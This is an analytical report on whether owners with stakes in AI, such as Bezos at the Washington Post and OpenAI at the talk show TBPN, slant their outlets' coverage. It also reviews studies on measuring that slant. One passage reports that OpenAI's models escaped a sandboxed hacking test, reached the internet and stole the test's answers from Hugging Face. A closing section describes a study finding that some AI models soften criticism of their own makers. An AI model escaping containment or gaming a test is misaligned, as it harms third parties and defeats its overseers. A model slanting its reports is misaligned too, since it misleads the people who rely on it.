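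FAIR repeated the figures in 2019 to support Sanders, who had suggested that Bezos's ownership explained the Post's coverage of him. Martin Baron, then the Post's executive editor, called the suggestion a "conspiracy theory". FAIR's reply in Common Dreams, *If You're Looking for Evidence of WaPo Media Bias Against Bernie Sanders*, adds that 48 percent of the Post's articles about Amazon were "uncritical", meaning they included no critical outside voices.

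This count is poor evidence of owner-driven slant. FAIR gave no figure for uncritical coverage at the Times or the Journal, and conceded that the Post "wasn't alone in its fawning coverage". It explained that reporters everywhere get ahead by staying on good terms with powerful sources, which doesn't depend on who owns the paper. There were also too few negative articles for a useful comparison. Six percent of 190 is about 11 articles, or around four per paper, so a difference of two or three could easily be chance.

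Johnson's categories also depended on his own judgment. Wieczner mentions harsher coverage from 2017, including a long article suggesting that Amazon could become a dangerous monopoly. A reader could reasonably call that article an investigation, an analysis or neither.

*Does the Billionaire Model Work?*, a Hong Kong Baptist University project, used software to compare the emotional language in 203 Post articles about Amazon with that in 281 from the Times. The articles were published between 2012 and 2015, and Bezos bought the Post in 2013. The software scored words for emotions such as anger, fear and joy. The pattern of scores was similar at both papers, with "anticipation" the highest at each.

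The content of the articles differed more than their emotional tone. The Times's articles averaged 1,500 words and the Post's 1,000. The Times wrote more about Amazon's finances and often mentioned other companies such as Google and Walmart, which rarely appeared in the Post's articles. That could mean the Post examined Amazon less closely as a business, or that the Times had more business reporters. The words "Bezos" and "Post" were more common in the Post, largely because its articles disclosed that Bezos owns the paper.

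The similar scores are only weak evidence that Bezos had no effect. The project's designers acknowledge that word counts may misrepresent reporting, that four years may be too short, and that the archive counted revised versions of one Post article as separate articles. The emotion software was built for tweets, and it would miss the difference between a calm article about a serious scandal and a calm article about a new warehouse. The project compares the papers over the whole period but does not report how the Post changed after the purchase relative to the Times. Both counts also cover only news, and only from years when Bezos left the opinion section alone.

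### Would another free-market page take the same line?

The campaign for data centers might look the same even if Bezos owned no shares in Amazon. Robinson, a critic from the left, writes that the Post has become "as hard-right on economics" as The Wall Street Journal. In its first year or so under the new instruction, the editorial board opposed rent control, higher minimum wages, free buses and capital gains taxes in the Netherlands. A board with those opinions would be unlikely to support a national ban on data center construction.

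The Journal is the most useful comparison because it is a large newspaper with a free-market editorial page and is not owned by a technology executive. When New York State restricted data centers, the Journal's editorial board objected that it was "blocking development" that would benefit local communities, according to The Week's *Data center ban*. The paper also published *Don't Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*, an opinion article by James Meigs of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The comparison is imperfect because the Journal's parent company, News Corp, earns about $50 million a year from OpenAI.

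Reason, which also has no technology owner, opposed Sanders's bill as "heavy-handed legislation". Even the Post's insults are common among conservatives. The Washington Examiner, for example, has published articles headlined *Luddites are winning the data center debate* and *The data center doomers must be defeated*.

Opposition to the moratorium also extends well beyond free-market publications. Bloomberg's editorial *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026) calls a national moratorium a "historic mistake". The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports local campaigns against data centers but criticizes the national plan from the left. The socialist magazine Jacobin and a guest essay in The New York Times also attacked the bill, according to *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill. An editorial against Sanders's bill is therefore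 almost no evidence of an owner's motives.

An editorial opposing the bill is weak evidence that the page is protecting its owner, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a free-market editorial page would oppose the bill 95 percent of the time if its owner had no stake, and 99 percent of the time if it was protecting its owner's stake. Seeing the page oppose the bill should then multiply the odds that it is protecting the owner by 99/95, or about 1.04. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to 51 percent. A dozen similar editorials would not add much evidence, because the same free-market beliefs would produce all of them.

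### Separating ideology from interest

Policies on which free-market principles and Amazon's profits conflict would be much more informative.

| Policy | Free-market position | Amazon's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Banning new data centers | Oppose | Oppose |
| Freezing electricity rates | Oppose | Oppose, if a freeze delays improvements to the grid |
| Tax breaks for data centers | Oppose | Support |
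| Making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need | Support | Oppose |

Suppose that a free-market editorial page whose owner had no stake in data centers would defend tax breaks for them 20 percent of the time, and that a page protecting its owner's stake would do so 80 percent of the time. A single editorial defending the tax breaks would then multiply the odds that the page was protecting its owner's stake by four. A reader who had thought this 50 percent likely would now think it 80 percent likely.

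The editorials that critics quote mostly concern policies like those in the first two rows. In October 2025, for example, the board criticized Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor of New Jersey, for proposing to freeze utility rates. It argued that holding down prices could delay "needed upgrades to energy infrastructure". FAIR saw this as helping Amazon, which would like households to share the cost of those upgrades. But free-market economists have long made the same objection to price controls.

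Bloomberg's editors addressed the issue in the fourth row in an editorial reprinted by the Miami Herald (2026). They supported data centers but wanted governments to make the companies pay for related infrastructure. Supporters of free markets usually accept that customers should pay the costs they create, so the Post's board would be siding with Amazon against that principle if it opposed such a requirement. Supporting the requirement would be good evidence that the board meant what it said about free markets.

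Tax breaks are a good test of whether the Post's editorials apply free-market principles consistently, because governments offer so many of them. Virginia promised Amazon up to $750 million to build its second headquarters there. FAIR says the Post was delighted, but that was years before the free-market instruction. Trump's order on data centers also makes some projects eligible for financial incentives, which a consistently free-market editorial board would criticize. FAIR mentions that a 2025 editorial praised Trump's investment in AI, but doesn't say whether the board liked the public money or the promise of lighter regulation.

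The Post editorial board's position on AI regulation could also indicate whether ideology is guiding it. Bezos has spoken favorably of the agencies that oversee aviation and medicines, but the board has called for privatizing air traffic control and closing the Surgeon General's office. If the board rejected a similar agency for AI, it would be less friendly to regulation than its owner is in public, which would suggest an ideological motive.

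The timing favors ideology as the explanation, but not decisively. Bezos already had a huge stake in Amazon when he bought the Post in 2013, yet the opinion section stayed on the center-left for more than a decade. It changed after he gave the free-market instruction. But his interest in AI was growing at about the same time. Project Prometheus, the AI start-up he helps run, became public that November, and Amazon was building data centers faster than ever.

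Readers' preferences probably don't explain the change. Truthdig cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which at least seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center near their home. Northern Virginia, next to Washington, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. A paper trying to please local readers would probably publish at least one column against data centers in six months. The Post may hope to attract conservative readers elsewhere, but its new opinion podcast has so far drawn a very small audience. One former employee told the media newsletter Status that the podcast seemed to be made "for an audience of one".

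The commentary on data centers is therefore a strong example of owner-driven slant, since Bezos set the opinion section's direction and chose an editor who agreed with it. It is much weaker evidence that his Amazon shares caused the slant. Bezos himself may be unable to separate his political beliefs from his financial interests, because a billionaire can sincerely believe in low taxes and light regulation while profiting from both.

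## TBPN, Time, the Los Angeles Times, CBS News and CNN

OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN on April 2, 2026. Its hosts discuss OpenAI on the show and also help the company with its marketing, so the business interest is much easier to see than at the Washington Post, where an editorial in favor of data centers might reflect Bezos's politics or his Amazon shares. The owners of Time, the Los Angeles Times, CBS News and CNN have also used their power over those outlets, but mostly in ways that have less to do with AI coverage.

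### Why OpenAI wanted a talk show

Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the purchase, told OpenAI's staff that the "standard communications playbook" didn't suit a company causing such a large technological change. She wrote that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a "constructive conversation" about AI with the people who build and use it, and that buying TBPN made more sense than recreating it. Sam Altman called TBPN his favorite technology show. He wrote that he didn't "expect them to go any easier on us" and that he would help by making "occasional stupid decisions", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*.

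The show was already easy on OpenAI. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former start-up founders who bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, and had known him for about 13 years. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of the website Gawker, as saying that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society.

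Coogan gave a similar account in July on Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026). He recalled that when many people were attacking OpenAI, he and Hays had a "weird contrarian positivity" about it. For instance, they love advertising, so they were delighted by the plan to put ads in ChatGPT and didn't challenge guests from OpenAI about it.

Much of the friendly coverage since April would probably have existed without the sale, so it is not by itself evidence of owner-driven slant. But OpenAI chose which show to buy, and a company that buys an outlet it already likes can get favorable coverage without giving orders. The purchase may also keep the coverage favorable when the hosts might otherwise have changed their minds.

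Eric Newcomer, who interviewed Coogan, asked why OpenAI would pay for praise it was already getting for free, since viewers would trust that praise less once OpenAI owned the show. Coogan replied that the value the hosts add should outweigh any loss of trust. After the show ends at 2 p.m., the hosts are available to advise OpenAI on marketing, especially for its coding tool, Codex, and its other business products. OpenAI had reason to want the help, since it had struggled with its public image for over a year and its top communications job was vacant (Fortune, 2026). Coogan said that improving Altman's public manner was not a priority.

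TBPN would need to raise OpenAI's value only slightly to pay for itself. Investors had just valued the company at $852 billion, so an increase of 0.015 percent would be worth about $128 million, slightly more than the highest purchase price given in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026). About 70,000 people watch each episode, far too few to change what Americans think of AI, but many are founders, investors and executives who choose which AI tools their companies buy. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told Michigan Public that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among industry insiders.

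### What the promise of independence covers

Coogan says the contract has a "big editorial independence clause" under which OpenAI "can't tell us anything". He also said on the day of the sale that the show is live, so the hosts don't have to clear anything with anyone. The live format does protect them, since an owner can't edit the conversation in advance.

However, the clause doesn't cover the hosts' second job. Someone who has spent the afternoon planning how to sell Codex will find it awkward to tell viewers the next morning that Anthropic's coding tool is better. Newspapers usually keep reporters away from the advertising department for this reason, but at TBPN the same people do both jobs.

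Defector, a sports and culture site, dismissed TBPN as "marketing in the ostensible form of media". TBPN says in its defense that it isn't journalism. Its president, Dylan Abruscato, told Television Academy that publicists and founders offer the show exclusive news dozens of times a day. He said he always sends them to outlets such as The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, whose reporters will ask harder questions. TBPN then invites the companies on to discuss the news.

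That defense has some force, since OpenAI can't use TBPN to suppress stories if the show doesn't break any. But viewers still rely on the hosts to judge which stories matter and how to interpret them, and an owner can benefit from those judgments too.

Advertisers have partly accepted the promise. According to Axios, The Wall Street Journal had reported that TBPN's advertising business would wind down after the sale. Coogan said that about ten sponsors had returned by late July, after having time to see whether the hosts still said what they liked. OpenAI also advertises Codex on the show. But sponsors mostly care whether the right people are still watching, so their return is better evidence about the audience than about the hosts' independence.

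### How the show covered OpenAI's worst week

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions switched off. The models escaped the sealed environment meant to contain the test, reached the internet, and stole the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action.

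TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), a 32-minute episode from July 22, led with the story and identified who was responsible. One host explained that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because the leading American ones treated its requests for help as hacking. He read out a security executive's advice that OpenAI should have had its models check the sandbox for weaknesses first. His colleague Tyler argued that the models had done roughly what the test asked, since it told them to look for exploits. The host disagreed, saying that the models had violated the spirit of the test, like a fighter who punches the referee.

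This was a better discussion than critics of the purchase might have expected. But the host also said that Codex had been "very, very careful" when he used it and that he hadn't seen any odd behavior, though he granted that there was a risk. His co-host marveled that nearly anyone could now build any software with Codex. Neither reminded viewers that OpenAI owned the show or that the hosts helped to market Codex. Nobody brought up whether OpenAI had broken the law or owed Hugging Face anything.

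The edition opened and closed with "Regulate Me", a spoof song made with an AI music generator, which the hosts introduced as a leaked single by the heads of the AI labs. In the lyrics, a developer begs the federal government to intervene because what he has built is too powerful. The song makes fun of OpenAI's leaders, among others, so the hosts evidently feel free to tease their owner. But it also makes a joke of the case for regulation on a day when OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules.

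Later in the edition, the conversation turned to what venture capitalists think of cheap Chinese models. A host gave viewers good advice that applied equally to him. He said they should look up any investor's portfolio before trusting that investor's opinion, to "understand their biases".

### Disclosure on the air

Coogan told Newcomer that the hosts don't mention OpenAI's ownership every time they discuss the company, though they have mentioned it on the air and OpenAI's name appears in the on-screen ticker. He thinks regular viewers already know, because news of the sale spread widely. That is probably true of people who followed technology news in April, but less true of someone who finds the show in September or who listens to the audio version and can't see the ticker.

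Coogan said the hosts often bring in someone else when OpenAI is the story. During a trial involving OpenAI soon after the sale, they interviewed Mike Isaac of The New York Times, whom viewers would recognize as independent. An outside reporter helps viewers more than a disclosure does, because he can supply facts and judgments that the hosts might avoid. But the hosts decide which stories are big enough to need an outside reporter, and the July 22 edition relied on other people's online comments.

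### Rivals and guests

Favoritism would be easiest to notice in how the hosts treat OpenAI's competitors, and the examples are mixed. On July 22 they discussed an accusation by Michael Kratzios, the White House science adviser, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had secretly copied an Anthropic model by training on huge numbers of its answers. One host broadly agreed that such copying, which OpenAI shares Anthropic's interest in stopping, was unacceptable. But he also gave the main objection, that American AI companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, and explained why small businesses like cheap models.

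The hosts then disagreed about competition. One doubted that anyone wanted two companies to take all the value in AI. The other answered that one dominant company would be terrible but "two isn't that bad". OpenAI would almost certainly be one of the two.

A week later, in TBPN's *U.S. Bans New Chinese Humanoids, Zuck's Op-Ed, eBay's $56M Lawsuit* (2026), the hosts read out parts of an article by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who attacked other AI developers for predicting doom while racing to build the technology. They gave him a friendly hearing, although Meta competes with OpenAI. They also mentioned an open letter in which employees of AI labs proposed that all the labs slow down together. One host said that if Elon Musk's company stopped training its Grok models, several other well-funded labs would still compete to do the same job, but that without Musk, America might never get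 a humanoid robot industry. OpenAI would be glad to see Musk turn to robots, but plenty of people with no connection to OpenAI share the host's opinion.

These two editions total an hour, while TBPN broadcast about 250 hours between the sale and the end of July. They are examples of how the hosts talk, but they are too small a sample to show how often the hosts favor OpenAI.

TBPN's June 10 program, *Facebook gets a movie, Anthropic gets a Fable* (2026), suggests a better comparison. It set aside almost 15 minutes for a safety debate over Anthropic's model Fable 5. If the hosts regularly spend longer on the dangers of Anthropic's models than on the dangers of OpenAI's, after allowing for how serious the incidents were, that would be a sign of favoritism. The guests that day included Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, but both are prominent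 enough that an independent show might have invited them too.

Axios asked in April whether executives from competing companies would still appear on TBPN, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) expected the sale to put off at least some guests and viewers. The guest list hasn't settled the question. Since the sale, the show has interviewed the heads of Spotify, Airbnb and the chipmaker AMD, none of which mainly sells AI models. By June it had hosted the chief executives of only two of the seven largest technology companies, Meta and Microsoft, and both had appeared before OpenAI bought it. The heads of Google and Tesla had not appeared either before or after the sale.

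### Would an independent TBPN sound different?

Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, by Kyle Paoletta, argues that the hosts' analysis closely follows what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and calls this "hardly surprising" given who owns the show. Paoletta quotes Hays on the Hugging Face break-in: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem."

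Paoletta's other examples weaken the case that ownership is the reason. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose show OpenAI does not own, was also more interested in the technical details of the break-in than in the legal questions. The venture capitalists who host the podcast *All-In* went further than TBPN's hosts did in their July editions. After a researcher left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, they speculated that he was part of an organized campaign for federal control of AI. Optimism about AI and impatience with regulation are normal on shows by and for technology investors.

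Those investors also have stakes in AI, so the other podcasts are not a neutral benchmark. Still, judging by them, an independent TBPN would probably talk about AI in general much as it does now. Any effect of the sale should be clearer in what the hosts say about Codex and its competitors, because OpenAI's interests there differ from those of the rest of the industry.

### Benioff and Time

Marc Benioff describes owning Time as a kind of public service. In December 2024 he said that "fair and balanced journalism" was extremely important and that he was proud to own the magazine, according to Fortune (2024). After CNBC reported early talks with Antenna Group, a Greek media company, he also denied having a deal to sell it.

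At about that time, Benioff wrote a cover essay for Time that hailed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a revolution in how people work and live. His company, Salesforce, had recently launched Agentforce, which does this sort of work in sales and customer service. Gizmodo's *Billionaire Marc Benioff, Owner of Time, Uses Magazine to Promote His AI* describes the essay, which gave the example of a large retailer whose agents answer customers, track inventory and reorder goods without human help. When Benioff promoted the essay on X, he praised the prospect of higher productivity without a larger workforce, and Gizmodo's writer asked why anyone would want an economy with fewer jobs.

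A signed essay is more honest than an anonymous editorial, because readers can see who wrote it and many will know what he sells. Chief executives often publish self-interested opinion articles, but few get the cover of Time, and it is hard to imagine the magazine offering it to one of Benioff's competitors for the same purpose. Shortly before Agentforce went on general sale, Benioff complained to GeekWire about "the mess that Microsoft has made" in AI. Time's reporting on Microsoft's AI products would therefore be a good place to look for the effect Kedia and Kim found at The Wall Street Journal, where coverage of the owner's rivals became harsher.

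Benioff has also criticized a New York Times investigation of apparent ethical conflicts involving David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising the White House on AI. TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article* reports that Benioff called the story "almost strategic sabotage" and said that America succeeds by "elevating builders, not tearing them down". A Time reporter planning a similar investigation would know how the magazine's owner might react. That could lead to self-censorship, but Benioff's comments don't show that anyone at Time has held back.

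Time has published tough pieces on AI under Marc Benioff's ownership. In January 2023 it revealed that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label disturbing text. Two months later it ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calling for governments to shut down the training of large AI systems. Both appeared before Salesforce staked so much on AI agents and before Time signed its 2024 deal with OpenAI, so they are better evidence of the magazine's habits than of how it handles its current conflicts of interest. Some of its later articles on Anthropic have disclosed that Salesforce is an investor, though it is unclear how consistently Time does this.

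Time's lists raise a different problem, because they give the magazine a reason to stay on good terms with the AI industry. Time publishes an annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and in December 2025 it named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Companies are eager to advertise their place on the annual list. When the 2026 list came out on a Thursday morning, companies such as the robot maker AGIBOT and the image library Shutterstock had announced their employees' inclusion on the newswires by lunchtime, according to The State of AI (2026). But magazines publish lists like this whoever owns them, and Benioff would gain from this one only if it favored Salesforce or companies Salesforce has invested in.

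### Soon-Shiong's machine-written replies

In October 2024, Los Angeles Times owner Patrick Soon-Shiong blocked the paper's planned endorsement of Kamala Harris, as Bezos did at the Post, and the editorials editor resigned. In March 2025 he introduced Insights, a tool that adds AI-written text to opinion pieces on the paper's website. It estimates where a piece falls between left and right, summarizes its main points, and sets out opposing views.

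Soon after the tool launched, its machine-written reply to a column about the Ku Klux Klan's hold on Anaheim in the 1920s mentioned accounts that played down the Klan as a response to social change. The paper removed the reply. The newsroom's union objected that editors did not check the analyses before readers saw them.

One of the tool's early replies was to an article in which three documentary makers warned about the unregulated use of AI in historical films. The tool classed the article as center-left and added an AI-generated counterargument at the bottom that AI makes historical storytelling more democratic.

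That was probably less bad than it looks, because the tool is designed to contradict whatever article it is attached to, and an essay praising AI should have received an equally critical reply. Outside companies, including Perplexity, supplied much of the technology, and the tool did not advertise Soon-Shiong's health businesses. A more realistic concern is that it presents every argument as one of two equal sides, even when the evidence strongly favors the author. Soon-Shiong has shown that he will put AI into his newspaper over his journalists' objections, but he could do that without interfering with its technology reporting.

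### CBS News and CNN under David Ellison

The best-known complaints about CBS News since the Ellisons took over concern politics, not AI. In December 2025, two months after Bari Weiss became editor-in-chief, she held back a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador where the Trump administration had sent migrants. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues the decision was political. Weiss said the report wasn't ready, and CBS broadcast it the following month. The dispute shows that an editor David Ellison chose will overrule an experienced reporting team at the last minute. She could do the same with an investigation of Oracle, but the prison dispute is not evidence that she would want to.

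CBS continued to broadcast alarming stories about AI after her appointment. In November 2025 *60 Minutes* interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the dangers of AI, and in December it reported on parents who blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for their daughter's suicide. Neither story threatened Oracle directly. A report on the debt Oracle has taken on to build data centers, or on who pays for their electricity, would be a much harder test of CBS's independence.

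The Ellisons have owned CNN since October 6, 2026. *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning* (Leeman, 2026) describes a segment four weeks earlier in which Ward, the network's technology journalist, made two anchors visibly nervous by explaining how AI might help someone create biological weapons. The segment is a useful record of what CNN was willing to broadcast before the Ellisons arrived, though it can't show how the network behaves under them. If warnings like Ward's became rare at CNN over the next year while other networks kept airing them, the change of owner would be an obvious possible cause.

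The most specific AI-related complaint is still Passantino's that the networks did not mention Musk's investment, which is about disclosure rather than the tone of their stories.

### Alibaba and the South China Morning Post

When Alibaba agreed to buy the South China Morning Post in 2015, Alibaba executive Joseph Tsai said that many Western journalists disapproved of China's system of government and that this influenced their reporting. Alibaba therefore had a stated interest in how the world sees China, as well as in its own reputation. The paper commonly discloses Alibaba's ownership in stories about the company.

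The paper's AI coverage can help separate the two interests, because Alibaba's Qwen models compete with those of other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the paper were equally enthusiastic about all of them, national pride or political pressure would explain it better than Alibaba's profits. If it favored only Qwen, Alibaba's ownership would be the more likely explanation.

### How strong the evidence is at each outlet

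The evidence that owners have used their power over these outlets is much stronger than the evidence that they have changed the outlets' AI coverage.

| Outlet | What the owner has done | Evidence that the owner has used the outlet or changed how it is run | Evidence that AI coverage has shifted in the owner's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN | Employs the hosts as marketing advisers and advertises Codex on the show | Strong | Moderate for Codex; weak for AI in general, because the hosts were friendly before the sale |
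| Time | Wrote a cover essay about the kind of product he sells | Strong, for that essay | Weak for the magazine's reporting |
| Los Angeles Times | Added machine-written replies to opinion pieces | Strong | Weak, since the tool argues against articles of every kind |
| CBS News | Installed an editor who held back a political story | Strong | Weak |
| CNN | Took control in October 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
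| South China Morning Post | Bought the paper with a stated view of how the press covers China | Moderate | Weak, and hard to separate from political pressure |

TBPN ranks first partly because its owner and hosts have been so open. Simo publicly announced the marketing work, Coogan discussed it with a reporter for an hour, and anyone can watch the show.

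## How slant in AI coverage could be measured

To measure whether owners slant AI coverage, a researcher first has to decide what coverage each owner would want. This is harder than with film reviews, where studios want praise. The coverage an owner with money in AI wants might vary widely between stories about a lawsuit, a power line, a bill in Congress and a warning of human extinction, and another owner might want the opposite.

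### Which way an owner would lean

The table shows the coverage that would suit each of three parties: a cloud provider such as Amazon, which rents out computing power; a model developer such as OpenAI; and an investor in one of that developer's rivals, such as Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce has a stake in Anthropic.

| Subject | Cloud provider | Model developer | Investor in a rival developer |
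|---|---|---|---|
| Company conduct | Gentle on itself and its biggest customers | Gentle on itself, harsh on rivals | Gentle on the rival, harsh on the developer |
| Data centers and energy | Stresses jobs and tax revenue over electricity bills | The same, because more data centers make computing cheaper | The same in general, but critical of the developer's own sites |
| Regulation | Against limits on construction; less bothered by rules that only its customers pay for | Against costly rules, unless they burden smaller competitors more | In favor of rules that burden the developer more than the rival |
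| Catastrophic risk | Disputed | Disputed | Stresses the danger of the developer's models |

All three owners want roughly the same thing only on data centers. Stories about company conduct best distinguish their interests, because one event can help one owner and hurt another. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't simply average the tone of all AI stories. If an outlet's coverage were 10 points too favorable to its owner's company and 10 points too harsh on a rival, the two would cancel out and the average would show no slant.

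A score for or against regulation would also be too crude, because companies often support rules they helped shape. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of news articles about large AI events. The researchers identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Coders would therefore need to record which rule a story favors and who would pay for that rule.

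Slant is hardest to measure in coverage of catastrophic risk, because people disagree about whether frightening stories hurt AI companies or help them. Such stories could hurt by driving away customers and inviting regulation. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, argue that bad publicity can push developers to fix problems before protests spread. They surveyed nearly 15,000 Germans and found that people who had AI's ethical problems in mind were more inclined to avoid the technology. But the survey covered problems such as unfair algorithms, and people may react differently to talk of extinction.

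Frightening stories could also work as advertising, since a system powerful enough to threaten humanity could presumably also handle routine business tasks. In a 2022 Washington Post article quoted in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged the press not to fall for "seemingly magical AI systems" promoted by corporations that gain from misleading the public. They were criticizing claims of superhuman intelligence, but warnings of superhuman danger often rest on the same belief.

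If researchers don't decide in advance which kind of coverage would serve an owner, they can interpret any result as slant. They could treat an increase in warnings about AI on CNN under the Ellisons as advertising, and a decrease as suppression. It would be better to commit to a prediction before looking at the coverage, and to score what each story says people should do about the danger. An owner who fears regulation and an owner who wants free advertising would both prefer a story in which the leading companies are managing the danger to one that calls for a halt. Reports of actual accidents belong under company conduct, because companies may object to them whatever they think of talk about extinction. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to have welcomed coverage of its models breaking into Hugging Face.

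### What studies of AI coverage have found

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most detailed study of how outlets cover AI risks. The researchers gathered 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that described harm from AI. This left 12,385 articles from 105 news sites in six countries. GPT-4o then summarized the 36,793 harms in these articles and sorted them into seven categories. The model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, when tested on 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand.

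The risks covered varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in about 45 percent of the South African articles, 37 percent of the American ones and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. In Britain the most common category was misuse of AI, at 38 percent, compared with 31 percent in the United States.

Within the United States, coverage also differed by political lean. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 26 percent of articles from right-leaning sites and 37 percent of those from left-leaning sites. Right-leaning sites wrote more about misuse (43 percent versus 36 percent) and about discrimination and toxic content (36 percent versus 25 percent), often complaining that AI was biased against conservatives. When covering failures of AI systems, right-leaning sites tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning sites wrote about unreliable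 chatbots. Allaham and colleagues base this last contrast on examples and did not count how often it held.

These differences make an owner's influence harder to isolate. Suppose the Post's AI coverage became more like that of right-leaning sites after Bezos changed its opinion section in 2025. It would probably say less about environmental harm, which would suit Amazon, but the paper's new politics would be enough to explain the change. The categories are also too broad for this purpose, because they group pollution from data centers with job losses and inequality. And the sample leaves out articles that mention no harm, so it can't show whether an outlet avoided the subject of risk.

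*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) shows why a researcher should also look at articles on other subjects. It compares 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 other articles from the same 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But the North American outlets' other articles were negative even more often, at 41 percent. Looking only at AI articles could therefore make generally negative outlets appear unusually hostile to AI.

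Piper and Pearman's next step, adjusting for tone, would be risky in a study of owners. The North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, and the gap fell to 5.0 points after the adjustment. In the prompts they list, they asked for the tone toward AI itself. If an owner influences coverage by softening this tone, adjusting for it would remove much of the effect the researcher wants to find.

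Vicsek and colleagues compared The Washington Post with newspapers not owned by technology executives. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published from July 2021 to June 2022. The Post was the most critical, with 50 percent of its articles mainly stressing AI's drawbacks, compared with 43 percent at The New York Times and 27 percent at The Wall Street Journal. The gap between the Post and the Times could easily be chance, since the sample included only 48 Post articles and 60 from the Times. The result is some evidence that Jeff Bezos had not made the Post's coverage enthusiastic about AI before ChatGPT appeared, but it does not apply to the years since.

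An article's tone varied more with whom it quoted than with which newspaper published it. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted only other people or nobody. An owner could therefore get friendlier coverage by leaving a newsroom too short of staff to call anyone besides the company. Vicsek and colleagues can't show that the choice of sources caused the difference, because a reporter who sets out to write a critical story will look for critics.

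No published study appears to isolate the effect of ownership on AI coverage. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that business-friendly publishers may partly explain why companies dominate AI news, but they did not test this. Several recent studies include no outlet owned by a technology executive. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analyzed the Times and the Journal, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covers the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, included 100 articles each from the Post, the Times and the Journal, but it sorted them by theme and reported no comparison by owner.

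In the closest precedent, Gloor (2019) compared the Post's coverage of Amazon before and after Bezos bought the paper, using the Times and The Guardian as a baseline. The number of articles about Amazon rose at all three papers, so without the baseline, the increase at the Post would have looked like an effect of his purchase.

### How Finke and Casper measured loyalty in AI models

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) offers a better method than any of these. It tested whether AI models go easy on the companies that made them. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them. Their 25 prompts included a request for a summary and questions about whether the author was fair and whether to boycott the company. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment, so they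 couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

Other AI models then judged the answers, without being told which company's model had written them. They gave each answer from 1 to 5 points for the favorability of its language, its content and its completeness, meaning whether it left out damaging facts. Finke and Casper averaged the three scores and split the result into parts:

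score = average + model effect + story effect + judge effect + prompt effect + θ × match + remainder.

The model effect accounts for a chatbot that is polite about every company, and the story effect for a scandal that is worse than others. The judge and prompt effects account for lenient judges and leading questions. The match is +1/2 if the story is about the model's own maker and −1/2 if it is about another company, so moving from another company's scandal to one about the model's maker raises the match by 1 and the expected score by θ. Finke and Casper call θ partiality and put it on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model always excused its maker and always condemned other companies.

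Partiality (θ) was 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. The xAI figure equals about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale. For Alibaba, Meta and Google, partiality was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Finke and Casper tested this by shuffling the remainders a million times and recording the size of θ after each shuffle. Only about two shuffles in a million produced a θ as large as OpenAI's, the smallest of the four clear effects.

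The results don't show why the four companies' models do this. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on text written by its employees. In a study of newsrooms, it would likewise be hard to tell an owner's orders from journalists' self-censorship.

### The same measure for newsrooms

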